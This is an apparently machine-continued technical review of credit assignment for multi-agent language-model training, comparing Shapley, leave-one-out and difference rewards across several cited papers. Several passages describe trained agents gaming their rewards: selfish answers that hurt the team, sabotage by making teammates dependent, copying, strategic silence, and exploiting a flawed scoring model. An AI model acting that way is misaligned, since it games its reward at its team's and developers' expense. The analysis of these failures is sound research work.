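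In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026), a stronger model acts as a coach for a team of language models and scores each action from 0 to 10. It is given the agent's role, inputs and action, and any results from tools. If the Modeler in a data-science team cannot find a file that the Data Engineer should have saved, the coach gives the low score to the Data Engineer. Judging an agent by its intended role causes no reversal here, because the method never multiplies the score by a negative credit.

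The coach's scores also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues found that the coach scored work on predicting numbers 0.51 to 1.80 points higher than work on sorting items into categories, depending on the agent and the stage of training. They also note that the coach criticizes each action without information about which improvements would affect the outcome. A Reviewer could earn high scores for careful comments that never change an answer and so would earn no Shapley credit.

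Another option is to keep a shared penalty but reduce it for steps that were probably correct. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied single agents that answer questions by searching. They counted a step as likely correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in successful attempts at the same question. For one model, 43.97% of the intermediate steps that received a penalty were likely correct by this measure. Their method multiplies a step's penalty by 1 − c, where c is the share of the step's documents that successful attempts also found, so a likely correct step receives no penalty.

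If the Reviewer's −0.3 were split equally and its warning had c = 1, the warning's credit would rise from −0.1 to 0. The total would then be −0.2 instead of −0.3, so this method protects a good message but does not conserve credit. It never turns a penalty into a reward. *RS-Claw-Evolution* similarly sets the advantage to zero for correction turns in successful runs with a negative advantage. Removing the penalty is safer for a developer who does not trust the judge enough to reward corrections.

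Fan and colleagues' labels show why some protection is necessary. In failed runs, the share of correct steps ranged from 25.5% on a question-answering benchmark to 64.3% on a tool-use benchmark. In successful runs, between 3.8% and 14.0% of steps were errors across benchmarks. A run's total therefore often has the wrong sign for an individual step, and an agent's total probably does too.

A developer can also measure what messages contribute instead of asking a judge. *CASI* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that sends five search queries at once to find advertisements. It saves each query's results, scores all 31 non-empty combinations and computes a Shapley credit for each query. It then subtracts the mean credit, scales and limits the differences, and adds them to the run's advantage. These adjustments sum to zero, so the queries' average advantage stays the same. Because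 the method adds the adjustments to the run's advantage instead of multiplying the two, a query with a higher credit never gets a lower advantage than one with a lower credit, even when the run's advantage is negative.

The quality of these credits depends on the evaluator that scores the combinations. Cheng and colleagues measured how similar their credits were to reference credits from replayed advertising auctions, with 1 as a perfect match. Their method's median similarity was 0.42, compared with 0.39 for scoring each query alone and 0.23 for leave-one-out credit. With another evaluator, their method was no better than scoring each query alone.

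Measuring messages this way is practical for parallel queries because removing one query does not change the others. In a conversation, removing a message can change other messages, so each combination could need a new run. The Reviewer's warning might also make no sense in a run without the edit it corrects.

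## What agents learn when credit can be negative

A developer can use each agent's credit as its reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to take actions that raise its credit, whether or not they raise the team's score.

Splitting the Shapley formula into two parts shows which actions those are:

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × v(S ∪ {i}) − Σ w(S) × v(S)

Both sums run over the coalitions S that do not contain agent i, and w(S) is the weight of S in the Shapley formula. The weights add up to 1, so an agent's credit is the weighted average score of the teams that include it minus the weighted average score of the same teams without it. The credit rises if any team with the agent scores more or any team without it scores less.

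An agent's Shapley credit is the weighted average score of teams that include it minus that of teams that don't. The agent usually can't affect the scores of teams that don't include it, so it learns to raise the average for teams that do. The full team has a weight of only 1/n in that average, or 1/3 for a team of three. An action that makes the full team worse can therefore still raise the agent's credit if it improves smaller teams enough.

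### When sabotage pays

Yang and colleagues claim that an agent can't raise its own share by sabotaging others, because sabotage lowers the coalitions' scores, leaving less to divide. This holds if the agent lowers only the scores of coalitions it belongs to. The average score with the agent then falls, and the average without it stays the same. If the Reviewer in the running example left its teams with 20% of their score instead of 40%, its credit would fall from −0.3 to −0.4.

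But an agent's share can grow while the total shrinks. Suppose a team has only a Planner, which scores 0.6 alone, and a Database agent with two ways of working. It can return raw tables, which answer no question by themselves but raise the Planner's score to 0.7. Or it can write a full answer of its own, which scores 0.5 alone but conflicts with the Planner's answer, so that together they score only 0.4. The Database agent's credit is

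Raw tables: (1/2 × 0) + (1/2 × (0.7 − 0.6)) = 0.05

Its own answer: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/2 × (0.4 − 0.6)) = 0.15

The selfish action triples the agent's credit but leaves the team 0.3 worse off. The loss falls on the Planner, whose credit drops from 0.65 to 0.25.

This conflict arises only if the agent acts the same way in both teams. An agent that could tell whether the Planner was there would write a full answer when alone and return tables otherwise. Its credit would be 0.30, and the full team would still score 0.7.

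The example reflects a general property of Shapley credit. As Hart and Mas-Colell proved in *Potential, Value, and Consistency* (1989), there is exactly one way to give every team a number, called its potential, so that the amounts by which it falls when each agent leaves add up to the team's score. Those amounts are the Shapley credits. Hart (1994), in *The Harsanyi Value*, computes the potential P recursively, starting from zero for the empty team:

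P(N) = [v(N) + Σ P(N without i)] / n

For two agents, the potential is half the sum of the two solo scores and the joint score. It is (0 + 0.6 + 0.7)/2 = 0.65 with raw tables and (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.75 with the selfish answer. When one agent changes its behavior and the others don't, its credit changes by exactly as much as the potential does. Agents that each improve their own credit therefore also raise the potential, which keeps them from endlessly undoing each other's changes. But the behavior that maximizes the potential may not maximize the team's score.

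Sabotage can also pay if an agent makes its teammates dependent on it, because this lowers the scores of teams without it. Suppose the Planner and the Database agent score 0.5 each alone and 1.0 together, so each has a credit of 0.5. The Database agent then starts saving shared tables in a format that only it can read. The Planner's solo score drops to 0.1 and the joint score to 0.8. The Database agent's credit is now

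(1/2 × 0.5) + (1/2 × (0.8 − 0.1)) = 0.6

This can happen through files that persist between runs, or through training, if the Planner never practices working without the tables. Yang and colleagues recognize the risk that one agent suppresses others to inflate its own credit, but the Shapley axioms they rely on do not prevent it.

The planner's reward in *Who Deserves the Reward?* creates a similar incentive. Part of that reward is proportional to the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. The planner can influence these credits because it also writes the final answer when a worker is masked. If a planner scores 1.0 with its only worker and 0.9 without it, the worker's credit is 0.1. If the planner's score without the worker falls to 0, the credit rises to 1.0 and this part of the planner's reward grows tenfold, although the team still scores 1.0. Because negative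 credits count as zero, this part of the reward is also the same whether a planner with one worker calls a harmful worker or a useless one.

### When duplication pays

An agent that duplicates another agent's work earns almost no leave-one-out credit, but under Shapley credit the two agents split the credit equally, as the identical Database agents showed. Yang and colleagues' claim that duplication earns almost no credit is therefore not true of Shapley credit. They name symmetry as a protection against duplication, but symmetry is the axiom that requires the equal split.

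In training, agents that split credit equally can earn more by copying each other than by doing new work. Suppose two identical Database agents each choose between a main question worth 0.6 and a side question worth 0.25. If both answer the main question, each gets 0.3, which is more than either would get by switching to the side question.

| Choices | Team score | Shapley credits | Leave-one-out credits |
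|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer the main question | 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 and 0 |
| One answers each question | 0.85 | 0.60 and 0.25 | 0.60 and 0.25 |

With Shapley credit, the agent on the side question gains 0.05 by copying the other agent, although the team loses 0.25. With leave-one-out credit, an agent that duplicates work on the main question gains 0.25 by moving to the side question.

The loss can be larger in bigger teams. In a team of twenty identical agents, each might choose between a main question worth 0.5 and nineteen side questions worth slightly less than 0.025 each. An agent on the main question always gets at least 0.5/20 = 0.025, which is more than any side question is worth, so all twenty end up there. The team scores 0.5, but it could have scored almost 0.975.

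*Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) studies a general version of this problem, in which agents choose resources and divide the value that each resource produces. One goal is to guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If the shares must also add up to the value produced, the only rules that guarantee an equilibrium in every such game are Shapley values and their weighted versions. With weighted Shapley values, even the best equilibrium can have only half the optimal value. The example approaches this ratio as the number of agents grows.

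Marden and Wierman (2013) reached a related conclusion in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*. If agents' rewards depend only on local information and add up to the total, no general rule for setting rewards can guarantee that the team's best outcome is an equilibrium. They avoided this limit by adding a state to the game, so that rewards no longer depend only on the agents' current choices. Teams of language models don't fit these games exactly, since an agent can do much more than choose a resource. But the two-question example is a game of this kind, and any team whose agents choose their own subtasks can face the same problem.

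### Difference rewards

A difference reward is the team's score minus a term that the agent's actions cannot change. Any action therefore changes the agent's reward and the team's score by the same amount. Leave-one-out credit is the usual example.

Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) describes two properties a good reward should have. A reward is factored if any increase in it also benefits the whole system. It is learnable if it depends mostly on the agent's own actions, so that a learning algorithm can detect their effects. The shared team reward is factored but too noisy to be easily learnable. Their "wonderful life utility" removes much of the noise by subtracting from the team reward the score the system would have had with the agent's action fixed at some default.

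In the selfish-answer example, the Database agent's leave-one-out credit is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for raw tables and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for its own answer. The difference of 0.3 is exactly how much the selfish answer lowers the team's score. Replacing the agent with a different default action can turn its credit from positive to negative, but it doesn't change this difference or which of the agent's actions earns the most credit. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states that the wonderful life utility stays factored whatever default the designer chooses, meaning that a change in an agent's action raises its own utility exactly when it raises the team's.

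For Shapley credit, the same is true of the agent's own stand-in, but not of its teammates' stand-ins. The selfish answer earned the Database agent more credit because Shapley credit counted its solo score, which it got while working with a silent Planner. If the Planner's stand-in is as good as the real Planner, the Database agent gets 0.1 for raw tables and −0.2 for its own answer, just as with leave-one-out. Capable stand-ins for teammates therefore reduce the incentive to be selfish. However, the Planner's credit in this case falls to zero, because the stand-in does its job equally well.

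Another option is to subtract the average score over the actions the agent might have taken. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* calls this the aristocrat utility and describes it as easier to learn from than the wonderful life utility, though harder to compute. If the Database agent gave raw tables half the time and its own answer the other half, the average score would be 0.55, and its credit would be +0.15 for the tables and −0.15 for the answer.

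The drawback of difference rewards is that they don't add up to the team's score. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues show how this follows from the simple games behind Shapley credit. Shapley credit splits each game's amount equally among the members of a group, while difference rewards give every member the full amount. In the running example, the Reviewer belongs to two groups that each lose 0.3, so its difference reward is −0.6, and the Planner's is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

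Conservation matters when the shares are payments from a fixed budget, but training rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total. In training, it usually matters more that an agent can't gain by making the team worse, which favors difference rewards. However, difference rewards can't protect against an agent that makes others dependent on it, because the agent then changes the term that should be fixed, which is the team's score without it. In the example with the unreadable tables, the Database agent's leave-one-out credit rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the team's score falls by 0.2. Difference rewards also don't guarantee that a team finds its best outcome. If two agents would do better with a new message format but errors occur when only one of them switches, neither gains by switching first.

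### The pull toward silence

If the credit calculation treats an absent agent as a silent one, an agent that stays silent changes no coalition's score and receives exactly zero credit. An agent that expects negative credit for speaking therefore does best by staying silent.

For the Reviewer in the running example, this is a good result. Its credit rises from −0.3 to 0 and the team's score from 0.4 to 1.0. But an agent can also learn to be silent before it learns to be useful. Suppose a Reviewer's edits earn +0.3 on 40% of tasks and −0.3 on the rest. If it edits every draft, it averages

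(0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × −0.3) = −0.06

Editing only the drafts that need it would earn 0.12 on average, but the Reviewer first has to learn which drafts those are. Until then, silence is better than editing everything. And once the Reviewer rarely edits, training has few edits from which it could learn the difference. (The next section describes measurements of agents holding back claims.)

Shapley credit can even reward silence from an agent that the full team needs. In team A from an earlier section, the Reviewer raised the full team's score from 0.6 to 0.8 but had a credit of −0.067, because it lowered scores in smaller teams. If it fell silent, its credit would rise to zero and the team's score would drop by 0.2. Its leave-one-out credit is +0.2, so a difference reward would encourage it to keep speaking.

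The action that earns zero credit depends on the stand-in that replaces an absent agent. If the stand-in is a null Reviewer that passes the draft on, approving every draft is the safe choice. If it is a frozen reference model, the safe choice is to behave like that model, and silence may earn negative credit.

Any cost of taking part makes opting out more attractive. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can either opt out and get zero, or join a project at a private cost and receive part of a fixed budget. Payments based on Shapley values may leave the agents with no pure Nash equilibrium, so they could keep joining and leaving. Payments based on marginal contributions always produce an equilibrium if each agent's cost is below the budget. When no cost exceeds 10% of the budget, every such equilibrium reaches at least 47% of the best value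 the budget could buy.

These payments, like Yang and colleagues' credit ratio, divide each agent's credit by the team's score, so the argument about the potential does not apply to them. A developer who trains on the ratio instead of the credit, and also penalizes long messages, could lose the stability that Shapley credit otherwise provides. The guarantee for marginal contributions also requires that adding an agent never lowers the project's value, so it does not cover harmful agents. Anagnostides and colleagues find that without this condition, a broad class of natural payment rules can lead to arbitrarily poor results.

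### Lazy agents

Agents can also stop contributing when nobody penalizes them individually. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines ReMA, a system for solving mathematics problems in which a meta-thinking agent plans and checks the work and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both receive the same reward for the final answer. After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank messages or copied its partner. In one case, the meta-thinking agent counted the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE but overlooked the repeated E. The reasoning agent returned a blank message and then repeated the wrong answer, 2,520 instead of 1,260.

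Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, and accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions to avoid trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6% but did not fully restore the agent's influence.

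They trace the problem to the training method, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run. Suppose two successful runs each have an advantage of 0.3, but one has two turns and the other has six. Each turn gets 0.15 in the short run and 0.05 in the long one, so the model learns more strongly from the short run. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied messages had fewer turns than the others, so this bias favored them.

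Zhang and colleagues' theorem implies that when advantages are negative, training discourages short runs more strongly than long ones. With an advantage of −0.3, each turn gets −0.15 in the two-turn run and −0.05 in the six-turn run. Yet they write that the bias also favors short runs in this case, because training penalizes them less. For a penalized agent, dividing the advantage by the number of turns would reward spreading harm over many turns.

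Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, has three parts:

1. It stops dividing by the number of turns.
2. It adds a reward for influence, based on how much the probability of the next message changes when a message is hidden. The method averages this over messages with similar meanings from different runs.
3. It lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

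With a 7-billion-parameter model, Dr. MAMR averaged 58.4% across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. The reasoning agent's influence also grew during training. On OlympiadBench, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 47.9% with the division by turns restored, to 45.3% without the influence reward and to 50.6% without restarts, so removing the bias was not enough by itself to reach the full accuracy.

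The influence reward is "Shapley-inspired" because it averages over several contexts, but it does not compare coalitions or measure whether a message helped. A Reviewer that replaces a correct figure with a wrong one has a lot of influence. Only the reward for the final answer counts against such a message, so a developer who adds an influence reward to discourage silence should give it a small weight. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1.

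ReMA's training collapsed after about 30 steps when a separate model scored each message. The paper attributes the collapse to the agents exploiting flaws in the scoring model.

### What the optimizer does to the sign

Yang and colleagues suggest using their message rewards with standard methods such as GRPO. But GRPO computes advantages by subtracting the average reward, which removes the information about whether a credit was positive or negative.

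| Credits in four attempts | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| −0.4, −0.3, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1 |
| −0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0 | −0.225 | −0.075, −0.075, −0.075, +0.225 |

In the first row, the agent does serious harm in every attempt, but the optimizer gets no learning signal. In the second, the optimizer makes the last attempt more likely even though it was harmful. This is still progress, since that attempt did less harm than the others. But the third row has the same advantages as the second, although every attempt in it helped.

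In the last row, one attempt earned zero, perhaps because the agent stayed silent. Training favors that attempt over the harmful ones. Negative credit can therefore push an agent toward silence only if the agent is sometimes silent during training. A Reviewer that always edits will learn to make less harmful edits, but it will not learn to avoid the penalty entirely by staying silent.

Using the credits without subtracting the average does not solve this problem. If every action earns an agent −0.3, each update makes the action it just took less likely. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, these updates cancel on average and only add noise.

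GRPO usually also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so they no longer reflect how far apart the credits were. Credits of −0.4, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2 give advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Credits of −0.301, −0.300, −0.300 and −0.299 give the same advantages, although differences that small are almost certainly estimation error. A developer can avoid amplifying this noise by leaving out the division or skipping groups whose credits differ by less than their margin of error.

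A helpful agent can receive a penalty if the developer subtracts the average credit across all agents in one run, instead of the average across attempts by the same agent. For example, if three agents have credits of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.33, so the third agent gets an advantage of −0.23 even though it improved the team's score.

### Shared weights and untrained agents

The analysis so far assumes that each agent learns separately. In many systems, however, such as ReMA, the agents are one model with different instructions. A penalty on the Reviewer therefore also changes the weights that produce the Planner's messages. If the Reviewer loses credit for replacing correct figures, the Planner may also become less likely to correct figures that are wrong.

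Conserved credits, such as Shapley credits, sum to the team's score if the empty team scores zero. This matters when agents share a habit. Suppose all three agents write long messages, and each agent's reward affects that habit equally. The total effect then depends on the sum of their credits. After the developer subtracts each agent's average across attempts, that sum is the advantage of the team's score, so the habit becomes more likely when the team does better than usual. Leave-one-out credits don't have this property, because their sum can fall when the team's score rises. Shapley credits also lose it if the developer divides each agent's advantages by their own standard deviation.

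A developer who wants to correct the Reviewer without changing the other agents can give each role its own weights, or a small set of role-specific weights on top of a shared model. This takes more memory, and the roles no longer learn from one another's experience.

Other agents do not learn. The Reviewer might be a fixed program, or a commercial model that the developer can use but not train. In either case, a credit of −0.3 would not change its behavior.

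The agents that do learn can still adapt to it. Suppose the Planner starts telling the Reviewer not to change any figures, and this stops the harm in every team that includes the Planner. The full team's score rises from 0.4 to 1.0, and the Planner with only the Reviewer scores 0.5 instead of 0.2. The Planner's Shapley credit is then

(1/3 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.5) + (1/3 × (1.0 − 0.2)) = 0.6

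The agent that contains the Reviewer's harm raises its Shapley credit by 0.25, from 0.35 to 0.6. Its leave-one-out credit would rise by the full 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8. The Reviewer's Shapley credit also rises, from −0.3 to −0.05, although the Reviewer has not changed.

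## What training experiments have found

He and colleagues trained teams with individual penalties and measured how often the agents were wrong afterwards. Four copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, searched software documentation for pairs of contradictory passages. Each collection of documents contained 20 planted contradictions. The team's answer included every pair that any member reported, and was scored by F1, which combines recall (the share of contradictions found) with precision (the share of reported pairs that are correct).

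### Charging wrong claims to their authors

He and colleagues illustrate their credit rule with a team of three and a simpler score. Each correct claim adds 0.25 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The team reports two of the four true findings and makes four wrong claims, so it scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Member | Claims | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
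| 1 | Correct claims A and B | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Correct claim A, one wrong claim | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 3 | Three wrong claims | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |
| Sum | | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

Members 1 and 2 share the credit for claim A, and each member is penalized for its own wrong claims. A team reward would give member 3 as much as member 1.

Under F1, the metric He and colleagues used in the main experiment, an agent that makes a wrong claim bears only part of the resulting loss. Suppose one member reports one of four true findings and scores 0.4 alone. A teammate's wrong claim lowers the joint F1 to 0.33. This loss of 0.067 occurs only when both claims are present, so Shapley credit splits it equally between the two members. If nobody reports a correct pair, every coalition's F1 is zero, and wrong claims lower nobody's credit, however many there are.

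The reward used in training also differs from the Shapley credit. Half of each positive share goes to the members whose messages it cites. If f(i) is member i's share after these transfers, N the number of members and R the team's score, the reward is

r(i) = 0.25 × R + 0.75 × N × f(i)

Without citations, the three members in the example get rewards of 0.91, 0.20 and −0.36. Including the team's score in the formula reduces the penalty, so a member whose credit is only slightly negative (above −0.028 here) still gets a positive reward. Citations can cancel a penalty completely. If the first member's claims cited only the third member's messages, half of the first member's 0.375 share would move to the third member, raising its share from −0.188 to zero. Negative shares do not move along citations, so a member that misleads a teammate into a wrong claim receives no penalty for that claim.

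The table shows the results on 16 held-out document collections after 40 training steps. He and colleagues trained the agents in teams of four and tested them in teams of four and eight.

| Training reward | Recall, 4 agents | F1, 4 agents | Precision, 4 agents | Recall, 8 agents | F1, 8 agents | Precision, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6.2% | 10.5% | 33.3% | 13.0% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
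| Own success | 5.5% | 7.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Imitating winning runs | 7.8% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 10.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 15.9% | 58.4% | 14.2% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

Only Shapley credit raised precision above the untrained team's. The figures for four agents imply that the team trained on Shapley credit made about three claims per run and got nearly two of them right. The team trained on team reward made about eleven claims and found slightly fewer contradictions. Even the best team of four missed more than 90% of the contradictions, and in teams of eight, Shapley credit improved F1 over the untrained team by only 0.6 points.

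Agents trained on their own success more than doubled their F1 when tested alone, but teams of these agents scored below the untrained team. A likely reason is that the agents often make the same correct claims but different wrong ones, which accumulate in the joint answer.

### When a claim is worth making

He and colleagues also calculate how probable a claim must be to raise the team's expected score. Suppose the team has made r different claims, h of them correct, and there are t true findings. A member considers one more claim, which is correct with probability q.

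Recall is h/t, so any claim with a chance above zero raises it on average. F1 is 2h/(r + t), and the extra claim changes its expected value to 2(h + q)/(r + t + 1). This is an improvement exactly when

q > h/(r + t)

which is half the current F1. If a correct claim adds 1/t and a wrong one subtracts c/t, the claim is worth making when q > c/(1 + c).

When the team finds little, a claim needs only a small chance of being correct to raise expected F1. With two correct claims out of three and 20 contradictions to find, F1 is 4/23, or 0.174. Another wrong claim lowers it to 0.167, while another correct one raises it to 0.25, so adding a claim with only a 9% chance of being correct raises expected F1.

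Further training runs tested several scores. The runs ranged from about 10 steps to 41, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

| Score | Credit | Threshold | Claims per run, early to late | Precision, early to late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of single passages | Shapley | 0 | 2.1 to 17.7 | 33% to 12% |
| Recall of exact pairs | Own success | 0 | 0.8 to 36.0 | 34% to 5% |
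| Recall of exact pairs | Shapley | 0 | 3.0 to 4.1 | 30% to 24% |
| F1 of exact pairs | Shapley | Half of F1 | 3.6 to 4.8 | 25% to 20% |
| Penalty for wrong claims, c = 0.5 | Shapley | 1/3 | 3.1 to 0.8–1.8 | 28% to 42–54% |

In the first row, agents trained on Shapley credit filled the answer with wrong claims, because wrong claims could not lower the score. In the last row, the larger penalty raised precision but also suppressed correct claims, because the small model's confidence rarely passed the threshold of one third. The team made only 0.8 claims per run at 54% precision, so correct claims fell from about 0.9 per run before training to about 0.4. This tendency to stay silent, described in the previous section, appeared within 12 training steps.

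The thresholds explain why agents trained on their own scores make too many claims. An agent's own F1 is usually lower than the team's, so its threshold is also lower, and part of the harm from its errors falls on its teammates. The thresholds do not explain why Shapley credit did so much better than team reward in the main experiment, since both use the team's F1 and encourage nearly the same unlikely claims. The difference may come from noise, because under team reward a member's reward also depends on everything its three teammates claimed, which makes the effect of one wrong claim hard to learn. The table also shows that precision under Shapley credit and F1 fell during the first ten steps, so the held-out figure of 58.4% does not reflect steady improvement.

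The transfers along citations made little difference. In a version of the task where each agent could open only some of the documents, 20 training steps improved F1 by 3.0 points with the transfers and 2.5 points without them, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The benefit therefore seems to come from the Shapley shares. He and colleagues did not train a team with the negative shares set to zero, so their results do not show how much of the benefit comes from the penalties and how much from dividing the positive credit more accurately.

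### Penalties for workers in SHARP

SHARP, the method of *Who Deserves the Reward?*, trains a planner that gives subtasks to workers, which carry them out with search and other tools. One model plays all the roles. A worker's reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

- a shared reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise
- the worker's leave-one-out credit, which can be negative
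- a tool reward for making valid tool calls.

Zhang's survey describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, but its formula uses only leave-one-out credit.

The table compares SHARP with a single trained agent and with MATPO, the strongest multi-agent baseline, which uses only a shared reward. All three use the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Single agent | MATPO | SHARP |
|---|---|---|---|
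| MuSiQue | 45.93 | 47.00 | 50.76 |
| GAIA-text | 27.97 | 31.65 | 33.70 |
| WebWalkerQA | 7.47 | 7.47 | 8.50 |
| FRAMES | 30.20 | 37.10 | 37.29 |
| Average | 27.89 | 30.81 | 32.56 |

SHARP's average is 1.75 points above MATPO's, a relative gain of about 6%. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% is an average over multi-agent baselines, most of them weaker than MATPO. More than half of the gain over MATPO comes from MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, and almost none comes from FRAMES. The advantage on MuSiQue also grew with model size, from 0.82 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.76 points at 8 billion.

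An ablation on MuSiQue removed individual credit from the planner, the workers or both. Accuracy was 47.00 with no individual credit, 47.60 with credit only for the planner, 48.00 with credit only for the workers and 50.76 with credit for both. The two separate gains add up to 1.6 points, less than half of the 3.76-point gain from crediting both roles. The score without individual credit is the same as MATPO's. If that baseline is MATPO itself, the 3.76-point gain may also include the effect of the tool reward.

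SHARP reduced harmful subagent calls (those with negative credit) from 5.48% to 4.40% of all calls and raised useful calls from 11.03% to 12.96%. With SHARP, about 83% of calls changed nothing. The penalty could explain the drop in harmful calls, but so could the shared reward, which also discourages calls that turn success into failure. The ablation does not separate the two effects, because it removes the workers' positive and negative credits together.

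Workers' negative credits count as zero in the planner's own credit, so choosing a harmful worker doesn't lower that credit, although the planner still loses the shared reward if the run fails. The worker receives the individual penalty, even if the planner caused the harm by giving it a badly worded subtask.

### Failed runs and successful runs

Because SHARP scores each run as a pass or a fail, a worker's credit has only three possible values.

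| Recorded run | Run without the worker | Worker's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 0 |
| Pass | Fail | +1 |
| Fail | Pass | −1 |
| Fail | Fail | 0 |

A worker can receive negative credit only in a failed run, whereas Yang and colleagues use Shapley credit only in successful runs. They present a theory without experiments and cite SHARP as evidence that this kind of credit assignment is useful. SHARP's results support individual credit in general, but its experiments did not test the penalties Yang and colleagues propose.

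With pass-or-fail scores, the two methods never penalize the same case. If the full team passed, removing an agent could not have improved the result, so a negative Shapley credit can come only from harm in smaller teams. On one kind of task, for example, team A's Reviewer had a credit of −1/3 although it did no harm in the full team. Yang and colleagues would penalize the Reviewer there, while SHARP would give it zero. If the Reviewer blocked a team that would otherwise have passed, SHARP would give it −1, while Yang and colleagues would leave the correction to their search for the first error.

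The two kinds of penalty can overlap when scores are graded. In the running example, Yang and colleagues would count the team's score of 0.4 as a success, and the Reviewer's Shapley and leave-one-out credits are both negative, so both methods would penalize the Reviewer.

### Credit for a Thinker

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization*, Li and colleagues train the Thinker and Solver introduced earlier. The Thinker's leave-one-out credit is negative when the Solver would have answered correctly alone but the Thinker's reasoning led it to a wrong answer.

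The next step can change this sign. The method subtracts a running average of the Thinker's credits, divides by their standard deviation and compresses the result to between −1 and 1 with the function tanh. The sign of the reward therefore shows whether the Thinker did better or worse than usual. Suppose the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.4. Credits of 1, 0 and −1 become rewards of 0.98, −0.24 and −0.99, so a Thinker that changes nothing receives a penalty. If the average is −0.1 instead, the same zero credit becomes a reward of 0.24.

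Negative credit also affects the Solver. The Solver's reward combines the team's score with the Solver's solo score, and the team's score counts for less when the Thinker has been less helpful. For the same standard deviation, the team's score has a weight of 56% when the Thinker's average credit is +0.1 and 44% when it is −0.1. A Solver with a harmful partner therefore has more reason to learn to work alone.

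Li and colleagues compared this method with a shared reward on mathematics problems, using the optimizer GRPO.

| Model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, counterfactual credit | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
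| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

The gains on MATH500 amount to 5 to 11 more correct answers out of 500. Results on AMC23 vary more, partly because it has only 40 problems. Across all five benchmarks, counterfactual credit did better than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. It did worse on MATH500, at 84.4% compared with 87.0%, when training used another optimizer, GSPO, and the model Olmo 3 7B. Overall, the evidence weakly favors individual credit. Each result comes from a single run, and the method used more computation than the shared reward because it also had to score the Solver's solo answers.

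A larger gain comes from comparing messages instead of removing an agent. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen and colleagues sample several messages an agent could send at the same point, let the team finish the task after each one, and compare the results. On MATH500, a team of two trained this way beat MAGRPO, the stronger of two baselines, by 8.28 points over five training seeds. This method routinely produces negative values, but they mean that a message did worse than the agent's alternatives, so a message can have a negative value even if the team would do worse with no message at all.

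### Signed and clipped credit

Isolating the effect of negative credit would require training two otherwise identical teams, one on signed credit and one on the same credit with negative values set to zero. He et al., SHARP and Li et al. do not report this comparison.

Some Shapley methods cannot distinguish harmful actions from useless ones because their credits are never negative. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) treats a model's attempts at a problem as the players and defines the team's value so that no attempt can lower it. In *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), the players are several candidate answers in one response, and the response gets the score of its best candidate. A wrong candidate adds nothing and gets zero credit. Training still discourages it, because the method subtracts the average reward of comparable responses, which is positive whenever any of them succeeds. Setting negative credits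 to zero therefore leaves some penalties in place and mainly removes the distinction between harmful and useless actions.

The closest evidence on negative credit comes from single agents. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give credit to each step of a task. A language model marks which subgoals each step achieves, breaks or repairs. The step's credit is the resulting change in overall progress, so a step that breaks a subgoal gets negative credit, and the credit is more negative if other completed subgoals depend on the broken one.

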